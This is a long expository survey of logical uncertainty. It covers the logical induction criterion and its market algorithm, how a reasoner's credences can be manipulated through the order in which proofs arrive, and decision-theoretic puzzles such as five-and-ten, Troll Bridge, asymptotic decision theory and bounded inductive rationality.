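Their algorithm passes the general test. To score a candidate credence for a sentence, it pairs each short program that accepts the sentence with a second short program that also accepts it. A pair rates well if the sentences accepted by both programs, among those settled so far, are true about as often as the candidate credence predicts. Each first program gets the rating of its best pair, and the candidate's score is the lowest of these ratings. The algorithm outputs the credence with the highest score.

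This gives a principled reason for a credence of about 0.3, which Hacking's rules did not. But the guarantee holds only in the limit as n grows, so it does not bound how far the credence for any particular tower is from that value. Garrabrant and colleagues also left open whether one algorithm could both pass the general test and have credences that converge to a coherent assignment. The logical induction criterion of 2016 combined the two aims.

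### Choosing the order of the proofs

A reasoner could start with the limited knowledge of logic that Garber described and update its credences as proofs arrive. In 2016 Demski showed that an opponent can manipulate such a reasoner using only valid proofs.

Suppose the reasoner's credences are computable, obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and are above 0 for every sentence consistent with PA. Let A be a sentence independent of PA, with a credence of 0.5.

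1. There is a theorem X to which the reasoner gives a credence of at most 1/2 on the supposition that A is false. If there were none, a program could accept exactly the sentences with a credence above 1/2 on that supposition. It would accept every theorem and reject every refutable sentence, which the argument about the sentence D rules out.
2. The opponent proves "A or X", which is a theorem because X is.
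3. The reasoner rules out the case in which both are false. This removes at least half of its credence in "not A", so the odds in favor of A at least double.

The credence in A rises to at least 2/3 after one such proof and 16/17 after four. The opponent can push it down in the same way with theorems of the form "not A or Y", and can keep moving it up and down forever, even if the opponent eventually presents every theorem. If lever A pays 10 when A is true and lever B pays a guaranteed 4, the opponent can decide which lever the agent pulls by choosing when to stop.

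Sam Eisenstat later constructed a prior without this weakness. It updates on having been shown a particular theorem, not only on the theorem being true, and its credences converge.

### The limits published in 2026

In June 2026 Mercier and colleagues showed that Gaifman's condition, which lets a reasoner learn general claims, is incompatible with uncertainty about arithmetic. Suppose a coherent assignment for PA satisfies the condition. PA proves every finite conjunction of instances of a true sentence of Goldbach's type, so each conjunction has a credence of 1. The condition sets the sentence's credence to the limit of these credences, which is also 1. PA refutes any false sentence of this type, so its credence is 0. The argument extends through the arithmetical hierarchy one level at a time, so every true sentence of arithmetic has a credence of 1 and every false one has a credence of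 0.

By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines such an assignment, so it is not even limit-computable. This result does not apply to Demski's prior, because that prior violates Gaifman's condition. For the same reason, the probability it gives a general claim can stay below 1 even after conditioning on every instance.

Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this difficulty in 1982 and proposed requiring definable credences only for basic empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white". These credences determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain almost no arithmetic, so the proposal gives up the rich language needed to express scientific hypotheses.

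They suggest requiring much less of a reasoner, perhaps only that it be certain of B once it has learned both A and "A implies B". This is close to Garber's 1983 rule. They also mention assigning probabilities to impossible worlds, but leave open how to define a computable assignment that learns logic in a useful way.

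## Logical induction, 2016

In 2015 nobody knew whether one algorithm's credences could both approach a coherent assignment and match the frequency of truth among similar sentences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm whose credences do both. The paper treats credences as market prices and requires only that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited gains while its losses stay limited.

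Under the usual argument for the rules of probability, a reasoner must avoid guaranteed losses even against a bettor who knows every digit of π. A logical inductor, meaning a reasoner that meets the new condition, only has to avoid being exploited by betting strategies that a computer can work out fairly quickly.

### Shares, theorems and traders

Every sentence has a share, worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each share, and must be willing to buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A price of 0.7 means the reasoner has a credence of 0.7 in the sentence.

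Another program, the deductive process, releases theorems. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to assign good probabilities to sentences before the deductive process reaches them.

A trader is a program that places orders each day, and it has to meet two requirements:

- **Speed.** The time it takes to write out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
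- **Continuity.** A tiny change in the prices changes its orders only slightly. "Buy 10 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p" qualifies, with negative numbers meaning sales. "Buy one share if p is below 0.6, and otherwise sell one" does not.

A trader can profit from trading on a sentence without knowing what it means. If S costs 0.3 and "not S" costs 0.5, the trader can buy both for 0.8. Exactly one of them is true, so the pair is worth 1.

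Shares in an independent sentence never pay out, because no proof or refutation exists. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings by what they would be worth in each "plausible world". A world assigns true or false to every sentence and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if every theorem released by then is true in it. Many plausible worlds contradict PA in ways that the theorems released so far do not rule out.

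A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it can lose in any plausible world on any day, but no limit to how much it can gain. A market satisfies the **logical induction criterion** if no trader meeting the two requirements exploits it.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, the proof arrives on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader has spent 4.5 by day 9, which is the most it can lose. From day 10 on, every share is worth 1 in every plausible world. By day 1,000 the trader has spent 500 on shares worth 1,000, and it keeps gaining 0.5 a day, so this market fails the criterion.

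A trader can also gain from shares that never pay out. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.2 and ten of B at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once the deductive process releases "A or B", at least one is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could exploit it.

### The algorithm

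Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion for any deductive process. Their algorithm simulates the traders and then sets prices at which they gain almost nothing:

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a time limit of the permitted kind. If a program has not produced a valid strategy when its time runs out, it places no orders that day. The list includes every permitted trader, and the algorithm never has to determine whether a program halts.
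2. **Cap the losses.** The algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It scales down the copy's orders whenever they could lose more than b in some plausible world. If a trader's losses are limited anyway, one of its copies has a budget large enough that the cap never applies.
3. **Combine the copies.** The algorithm adds up all their orders, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active at once. With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most 2. If any copy gains without limit, so does the combined trader.
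4. **Set the prices.** On day n, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader's orders gain at most 1/2ⁿ in any world.

The gains allowed in step 4 add up to at most 1 over all days. The combined trader therefore cannot exploit the market, and neither can any trader on the list.

The prices in step 4 depend on the orders, which depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this circularity with a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping the price between 0 and 1. Since the orders are continuous, so is the rule, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader either places no order for a share, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0, so it cannot gain anything. The algorithm then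 searches for fractions close enough to such prices.

For example, suppose one trader has a weight of 1/2 and orders 0.8 − p shares of a sentence, while another has a weight of 1/4 and orders 0.2 − p. The combined order is

½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.2 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p,

which is 0 at p = 0.6. At that price, the first trader's weighted order is to buy 0.1 of a share and the other's is to sell 0.1.

Without continuity, there might be no price that prevents a trader from profiting. For example, the lemma behind Gödel's theorem lets us construct the sentence "the price of this sentence on day 5 is below 0.5", which is true if its price that day is below 0.5 and false otherwise. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would profit at every price.

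### Pricing the digits of π

Let φₙ be the sentence "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7", and suppose a market always prices φₙ at 0.04 on day n. Known methods need at least about 10ⁿ steps to find the digit, so a trader cannot compute the digit in time, but it can bet on the frequency of 7s.

The trader buys one share at 0.04, waits until the deductive process settles that digit, then buys another. If a tenth of the digits it bets on are 7s, 1,000 shares cost 40 and pay about 100. Its losses from early bad luck are limited because the frequency of 7s eventually approaches 1/10, after which its gains keep growing. Its orders shrink gradually to zero as the price approaches 0.1, which satisfies the continuity requirement.

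A simplified market shows how the price moves. Suppose trader A orders a × (0.10 − p) shares of each new digit sentence and trader B orders b × (0.04 − p), where a and b measure how much each can afford to risk. Their orders cancel when

p = (0.10a + 0.04b) / (a + b).

| A's size a | B's size b | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 |

At a price of 0.05, B sells shares that are worth 0.10 on average. As the digits are settled, B loses money and must place smaller orders to stay within its budget, while A can afford larger ones. The price rises toward 0.10, where neither buying nor selling makes a profit on average.

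### Convergence and coherence

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 0.2 each time. Its possible losses would stay small if it never held more than one share.

The limiting prices are coherent. The proof of coherence turns each possible violation into a trading strategy. For example, if the limit for a theorem were 0.9, a trader could wait until the theorem was proved and then buy a share every day, gaining about 0.1 on each.

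Demski's 2012 prior also has a computable approximation that is coherent in the limit. The 2016 advance was that many prices become reasonable before the deductive process proves or disproves the corresponding sentences.

### Learning theorems ahead of their proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, with the nth theorem ready by day n, then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Otherwise a trader could profit without limit by repeatedly buying underpriced theorems and waiting for their proofs.

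Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general, and the program takes longer to run on larger inputs. PA can still prove the claim for any particular input by reproducing the calculation. The price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" therefore approaches 1 as n grows, perhaps long before anyone could finish running the program on n. The day-n prices of the three separate outputs also approach a total of 1, even if nobody can predict which will occur.

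"Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, Hardy could reasonably believe a new one that he could not yet prove.

As a special case, if someone can quickly write down a sequence of programs that all halt, the price of "the nth program halts" approaches 1 on day n. If the programs all provably run forever instead, the price approaches 0. This does not solve the halting problem, because it covers only sequences in which every program provably halts or every program provably runs forever.

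### Frequencies and calibration

A different theorem covers sentences whose truth no quick pattern predicts, like those about the digits of π. Suppose every sentence in a sequence that can be generated quickly can be proved or refuted, and no permitted way of selecting sentences, even one that uses the market's prices, yields a group whose long-run frequency of truth differs from p. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. For "the 10ⁿth digit is a 7", this gives 0.1 if the digits are that hard to predict, which nobody has proved.

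The prices are also calibrated in a limited sense. Among the sentences in such a sequence whose prices on their own days are close to 0.8, the fraction that are true converges to a value close to 0.8, if it converges at all.

The proportion of true sentences in a sequence may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, where all the sentences in a cluster say that the same very distant digit of π is even. A probability of 0.5 is sensible for each sentence. But after the first four clusters, 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences depend on a single digit, so either at least 90% of the sentences are true or at most 10% are. A reasoner who assigns sensible probabilities can therefore look badly calibrated for long periods.

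### Independent sentences

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price approached 0, a trader that starts with 1 could buy a share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would collect more and more shares without ever spending more than 1 in total. Because the axioms never refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which all the shares pay out, so the trader's gains would have no limit. The price cannot approach 1 either, because a similar trader could then make unlimited gains by selling shares.

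The limit is at least C × 2^−κ, where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a constant for the market. This lower bound is closer to 0 for more complicated sentences. With κ = 1,000, the factor 2^−κ is about 10^−301.

The market can also give a positive limiting price to infinitely many axioms at once. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, so if each had an independent probability of 1/2, the probability that all of them are true would be 0. But if ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor that starts from pure logic gives "the first n axioms of ZFC are all true" a limiting price that stays above some fixed positive number as n grows.

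Conditional prices let a designer add axioms to a logical inductor later. The price of a sentence S conditional on a sentence A is the price of "S and A" divided by the price of A, capped at 1 because early prices can be incoherent enough to push the ratio higher. If A is consistent with the original axioms, these conditional prices form a logical inductor for those axioms plus A. The designer can therefore use one market to see how credences would change under different axioms.

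The limiting price of a general claim can be strictly between 0 and 1 even when every instance of the claim is a theorem. In a market based on PA, the day-n price of "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But the limiting price of "PA is consistent" is below 1, and the false sentence "PA is inconsistent" keeps a positive price forever.

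This is the cost of giving up Gaifman's condition, which no limit-computable coherent assignment for PA can satisfy.

### Self-reference and self-trust

PA can describe the market algorithm, so some of its sentences are about the market's own prices. Let the nth sentence in a sequence be "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8". As n grows, the sentence's price on day n approaches 0.8. At a price of 0.7 the sentence would be true and traders would buy, while at 0.9 it would be false and they would sell. The prices end up so close to 0.8 that no permitted trader can profit from predicting which side of it they will fall on.

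For other sentences, today's price approaches today's expectation of a later price. Suppose the market today gives a probability of 1/2 that a sentence's price will be 0.9 next year and 1/2 that it will be 0.3. Its price today should then be about 0.6. If today's price predictably differed from that expectation, a trader could profit by buying or selling now and reversing the trade later.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger form of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 0.95, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 0.95 today under that supposition, even if it otherwise considers the sentence unlikely. It avoids the obstacle Löb's theorem poses for PA because it only assigns a high probability to its later judgments being correct.

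The theorem has to allow for exceptions. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price next year is below 0.5. If that price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so its price today, conditional on that, should be close to 0. The theorem therefore gives only partial weight to later prices just above the threshold, instead of using a sharp cutoff.

Self-trust relates today's prices to expected later prices. It does not imply that the later price of a particular sentence will be closer to the truth.

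### Guarantees only in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone sets every price to 0 on day 23. The same is true if someone changes the prices on the first billion days, because traders can gain only a limited amount from this. The criterion therefore puts no bound on the error in the price of a single sentence on a single day.

The trader that bets on digits of π shows how slow convergence to the limit can be. Suppose the deductive process settles the Nth digit on about day N. On day 1, the trader buys its first share, a bet on the 10th digit. When that bet settles on day 10, it buys its second share, a bet on the 10^10th digit. It can buy its third share on day 10^10 and its fourth on day 10^(10^10). Other traders could spread smaller bets over many digits at once, but they would also have to limit their open bets until those bets settled.

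No program can work out in advance how long to wait. Suppose one could compute, for every sentence S and every ε, a day after which the price of S always exceeds 1 − ε if S is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once:

1. Search for a proof of S.
2. For ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, search for a day after the computed one on which the price of S is still at most 1 − ε.

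If S is a theorem of PA, only the search for a proof succeeds. If S is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the search through the prices eventually succeeds. Together, the two searches would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of PA, which no program can do.

The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. It finds each day's prices by trying one list of prices after another. With 100 sentences and only eleven allowed prices (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), there are about 10^104 possible lists. The total running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and prices, and "Logical Induction" does not specify that order.

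Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture cannot tell the algorithm to concentrate on it. The algorithm does not choose what to compute by the value of computation, and it gives no readable explanation for its prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, acknowledge that how the algorithm updates its credences is "not very transparent".

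### Replies and later work

The proof that there is no computable waiting time uses only the facts that a program can compute each day's price and that the limit is below 1 for every sentence that is not a theorem. Any other method with these properties also lacks a computable waiting time, so a designer who wants a known waiting time has to give up one of the properties or settle for a smaller set of sentences.

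Mercier and colleagues take two requirements for a theory of inductive reasoning from Putnam. Its language must be rich enough for science, and a reasoner must be able to use its probabilities. A logical inductor has such a language, and a program can compute its price for any sentence on any day. But no program can compute all the limiting prices, and most of the guarantees concern either those prices or how prices behave as the day number n grows.

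Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but whose basic method of giving more weight to predictors that have done well is common in machine learning. They suggest limiting the algorithm to a narrow subject and a small collection of fast traders, and using standard approximation methods to find roughly stable prices. Whether this would work well was an open empirical question in 2016.

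I think this defense succeeds for the criterion as an account of good long-run credences. But the criterion gives an agent little reason to rely on a particular price today, since a market with absurd prices today can also meet it. A practical version would need a record of good predictions on settled questions, and its users would have to judge whether an open question resembled the settled ones.

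Another approach is to estimate a probability from arguments about the sentence itself. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts this with logical induction, which relies on the track records of algorithms. The paper builds on a 2022 proposal by Christiano and colleagues that an estimator should presume two quantities are independent unless it has an argument that they are not. The coin-toss estimate for Antihydra presumed independence in this way. Such an estimate can apply to a single sentence without a long series of similar ones, but it may be badly wrong if the quantities are connected in a way nobody has noticed.

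In 2026 Levine suggested using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. Unlike FairBot, a logical inductor could assign a probability to "my opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

### The four test cases

PA proves or disproves that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, so the price of that claim eventually approaches 0 or 1. Before then, a price of 0.1 seems right. The theorem about frequencies gives that price in the long run for the sequence of 10ⁿth digits, if they are hard enough to predict. But this digit is only the 100th in the sequence, and the prices might not come close to 0.1 until the millionth, so the theorem does not guarantee a sensible price for this one.

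**Antihydra.** In a market based on PA, the price of "Antihydra halts" approaches 1 if Antihydra halts and 0 if PA proves that it runs forever. If it runs forever but PA cannot prove this, the price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

In both cases where Antihydra runs forever, the day-n price of "Antihydra halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 as n grows, for every computable function f. This may be enough for an engineer who only needs to know whether the machine will halt within some definite time. The theorems do not guarantee that the market will ever reach the tiny probability given by the coin-toss estimate. A trader could bet according to that estimate, but with only one machine and no proof yet, it would have no series of settled bets to profit from.

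Suppose ZFC is consistent. In a market based on PA, the limiting price of "ZFC is consistent" is strictly between 0 and 1, as long as PA proves only true statements about what programs do. But for every computable function f, the price on day n of "ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. If the designer adds a large cardinal axiom that implies the consistency of ZFC, the price of "ZFC is consistent" also approaches 1, though that price is only as trustworthy as the new axiom.

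**The continuum hypothesis.** If ZFC is consistent, the price of the continuum hypothesis in a market based on ZFC also converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. The criterion does not specify the number, so one market might settle on 0.3 and another on 0.7, and none of the theorems would show that either price was wrong. But the hypothesis's price conditional on every set belonging to Gödel's universe L approaches 1 in every such market, because ZFC proves the hypothesis from that assumption.

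The limiting price of the continuum hypothesis is the total probability of the complete extensions of ZFC in which it holds. This makes sense even if Feferman was right that the hypothesis has no definite truth value. But we cannot tell from the price whether it has one. The sentence "ZFC is inconsistent" also keeps a positive price forever in this market, even though it is false if ZFC is consistent.

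## Acting on a logical inductor's credences, 2016 onwards

A logical inductor assigns a credence to every sentence, including sentences about what an agent will do and what it will gain. The obvious way to act on these credences is to take the action with the highest expected utility. This works well enough if the uncertain fact does not depend on the agent's choice, but it can fail badly if the fact concerns the agent itself.

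### When the fact does not depend on the choice

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent choosing between a guaranteed 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. As with the levers, the agent multiplies credences by payoffs. If the price of "the digit is 1" is 0.5, the bet has an expected payoff of 0.5, so the agent should take the 0.6. If the price is 0.7, it should bet. The agent needs only one price because neither option changes the digit.

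An error in the price matters only if it changes the choice. If 0.5 is the right credence, an agent with a price of 0.55 still takes the 0.6, while one with a price of 0.9 bets and loses 0.1 per round on average. An agent using a logical inductor's prices should avoid such losses over a long series of bets, but not necessarily on the first one.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a $5 or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. They use this example to show how an agent can go wrong when it reasons about its own program. The program's behavior is a mathematical fact, so the agent may be able to work out its choice before making it.

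To compare the bills, the agent needs to know what it would get in each case. The usual formula for a conditional probability gives

P(gets $10 | takes the $10) = P(takes the $10 and gets $10) / P(takes the $10).

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

An agent that relies on proofs has a worse problem. Suppose it searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

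1. Suppose PA proves S. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false.
3. So if S is provable, S is true, and PA can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent therefore takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S spurious. Each step is valid and S is true, but the agent can't learn from S what it would have gained by taking the $10.

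An agent that relies on a logical inductor's prices can fail in a similar way. Traders can make bets conditional on an action, which are refunded if the agent does something else. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. These bets set the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The first bet was accurate and the second is refunded, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same every day. Other traders make more accurate predictions but have too little money to move the prices. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with pointing out, in 2017, that maximizing expected utility over an inductor's prices fails for this kind of reason. Benson-Tilsen proposed learning an action's consequences from the choices of similar earlier agents, but thought this scheme probably had the same weakness.

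More experience doesn't correct the error, because the agent never takes the $10. A little uncertainty about its own behavior may not help either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would probably do other harmful things, so the agent expects going right to turn out badly, and it is making a mistake if that is its only reason for going left.

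### Forced exploration

One remedy is to make the agent take every action occasionally. If it chooses a bill at random in 1% of rounds, it sometimes takes the $10, and a trader who bet that doing so would pay $0 loses money. The prices become more accurate, and the agent learns to take the $10 in nearly every round.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. A designer can prevent such predictions by making the agent take any action that it assigns a probability below some small ε.

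Exploration can be very harmful. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. If the agent has a 1% chance of pressing it each round, it is more likely than not to have done so after 69 rounds.

Random trials can also mislead, because an unpredictable action may have different effects from a habit. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have predicted it. An applicant that concluded from this that stealing is profitable, and adopted it as a policy, would not get the job.

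*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* discusses a similar problem with a predictor weaker than the agent. Suppose the agent receives $1,000,000 multiplied by the market's price for "the agent takes action 1", plus $1,000 if it takes action 2. An agent that reliably took action 1 would get about $1,000,000 per round. But the market's prices don't distinguish random trials from other rounds, so they don't depend on what the agent does in the trials. Action 2 therefore pays $1,000 more in each trial, and the agent learns to take it. The price of action 1 then falls, and the agent loses nearly all of the $1,000,000.

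### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents an example by Sam Eisenstat in which logical reasoning overrides good evidence. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay put for 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In one version, the agent gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and normally takes the action with the highest expected utility, staying put in a tie. It also follows the "chicken rule", which makes it take any action to which it gives probability 0. The rule stops it from proving in advance that it will not take an action, which is how spurious proofs arise. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

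Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10".

1. Suppose PA proves B. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
2. If it crosses anyway, it must be following the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
3. So if B is provable, B is true, and PA can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent never crosses, although the bridge would have held if the agent had crossed in expectation of a gain. It would stay put even if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would cause one.

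One reader replied that the agent's reasoning seemed sane, since crossing would show that its logic was inconsistent. Demski answered by comparing the agent to a chess player considering an unusual move. The player has to work out where the move leads before judging it insane. A player who starts by assuming that only a mad player would make the move, and that a mad player would go on to lose, could reject a good move on those grounds alone.

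Demski reports that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing. The post omits the derivation. *Passing Troll Bridge* concludes more tentatively that an inductor whose prices jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears will probably end up refusing to cross, and that the standard inductor has a different loophole that appears to allow the same result.

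Demski does not claim that such situations are common. The example tests theories about what would happen if an agent acted differently, and it makes the chicken rule hard to defend. But dropping the rule would bring back spurious proofs, which Demski considers a much more common problem.

### Supposing that a theorem is false

If an agent's program makes it take the $5, then "the agent does not take the $10" is a theorem. Asking what the agent would gain by taking the $10 therefore means asking what would happen if a theorem were false.

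We can use a causal model to evaluate counterfactuals about ordinary events. To suppose that the cook's egg had been rotten, we change the egg in the model, keep its surroundings the same and work out the effects. *Counterfactuals thick and thin* observes that we have no comparable method for logical uncertainty. As with the levers, an agent that supposes a different digit of π has no accepted rule for how much of the remaining arithmetic to keep.

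One idea is to use the length of proofs, since an agent can explore a false supposition until it meets a contradiction. *Counterfactual Induction* builds a market around this idea. A supposition's value, however, depends on how it is written, because proving two versions equivalent also takes steps. Troll Bridge began as a counterexample to this approach.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* tries another method, which scores a complete but possibly inconsistent theory by its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency check. This gives every sentence a score, but the notes report problems with the next step, evaluating what an agent would do "if a digit of pi was different".

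Demski suggested in 2021 that the agent's expectation for an action should be a separate judgment, not something it calculates from conditional probabilities. Demski argues that the two should still agree in practice, because a bettor can exploit an agent for which they differ. Separating them would block the Troll Bridge argument at its second step. Even assuming that PA proves B, the agent's separate expectation for crossing could remain 10. It could then cross without using the chicken rule, and the bridge would hold. Demski had not yet constructed a system in which the two expectations come to agree without logic forcing them to.

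### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory avoids both forced exploration and suppositions about false theorems. The agent has a finite list of models of its situation, called embedders. Each is a function that gives a payoff for any way of acting, so the agent can evaluate an action without supposing that its own program takes it. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It discards any model whose payoff for the agent's own behavior does not match what the inductor expects the agent to receive in reality.
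2. For each remaining model, it asks the inductor how much an agent that optimized for that model would gain in it.
3. It acts on the model with the highest figure.

Suppose the agent has been taking a $5 bill over a $10 bill. One of its models predicts a payoff of $10 for taking the $10 bill, and another predicts $0. Both correctly predict a payoff of $5 for taking the $5 bill, so both pass the first step. The agent then acts on the model that predicts the higher payoff and takes the $10 bill. If that prediction had been wrong, the agent would have learned to discard the model.

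The theory also does well against the weak predictor. Its models evaluate policies such as "always take action 1", including their effect on the predictor, so the agent can learn that this policy earns about $1,000,000.

This optimism is safe only if the list of models is finite. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, and the agent has an infinite list of models in which the shocks stop after one press, two presses, three presses and so on. However many shocks the agent has received, some model still predicts that the next press will be pleasant.

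The original paper claimed that the method does at least as well as every policy on its list, but the 2018 write-up gives a counterexample. A predictor works out which of two boxes the agent's method will choose and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10. The agent ends up choosing each box about half the time and averages about $5, while an agent that always took the plain box would average about $500. This may be an unfair test, since the predictor penalizes one method of choosing. The write-up proposes a condition to exclude such cases, but leaves open whether the method then does as well as it should. The write-up also treats each choice separately, so it does not cover plans with several steps.

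### Bets on a fact that is already settled

Counterfactual mugging is a puzzle that normally uses a coin. In a mathematical version, a predictor computes the millionth digit of π. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $1,000. If the digit is odd, it gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

Before the agent has worked out the digit, its credence in "even" is 0.5, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Once it has verified that the digit is even, paying only costs it $1,000. An agent that acts on its current credences refuses, although it would earlier have wanted to commit to paying. An agent using asymptotic decision theory also refuses.

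Demski and Garrabrant give a less fanciful example of the same structure. Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing in those rounds, but Bob infers that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she holds a high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, p is always 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each round. But whenever she holds a low card, she would do better in that round by showing it.

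For a coin or a card, the agent can choose the policy that its original credences recommend, but it is less clear what this means for a digit of π. A logical inductor has no fixed prior to which the agent could return. Its early prices may be absurd, and its later prices may already reveal the digit. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that consistency seems to require an unchanging "logical prior". The agent would then have to keep paying even once the digit was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

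A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that the bet may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to know what the agent would have done after correctly verifying that it was even, but no correct calculation could have given that result. This problem disappears if the agent does not check the digit, because the predictor can tell it that the digit is even.

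### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues gave up calculating expected utilities from the prices of sentences. Their agent faces a series of choices with payoffs between 0 and 1. In each round it picks an option and estimates what that option will pay. It takes advice from hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a payoff. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

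- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than the payoffs it receives.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's total payoff in these tests, minus its total promises, must fall without limit.

An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, makes the choice and collects the payoff. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks toward 0, so it has almost no effect on the long-run average. But each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even one that has lost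 everything can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

An agent might repeatedly choose between a guaranteed 0.6 and the value of a new binary digit of π. A cautious hypothesis recommends the 0.6 and promises 0.6, while a rash one recommends the digit and promises 0.9. The rash hypothesis wins at first, but each win pays out 0.9 of its wealth for an average return of 0.5. If it starts with a wealth of 4, its wealth falls below 0.6 after about nine wins. The cautious hypothesis then takes over, and always gets back exactly what it pays. The rash one wins again whenever it has saved enough, but this happens less and less often.

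The agent estimates only the payoff of the option it takes, so it doesn't need a credence for every sentence or an estimate of what the other options would have paid. It tests a hypothesis about an option's payoff by taking that option. In the five-and-ten problem, where taking the $5 pays 0.5 and taking the $10 pays 1, the hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" is always correct. The agent can reject it only finitely often, so in the long run it takes the $10 in almost every round.

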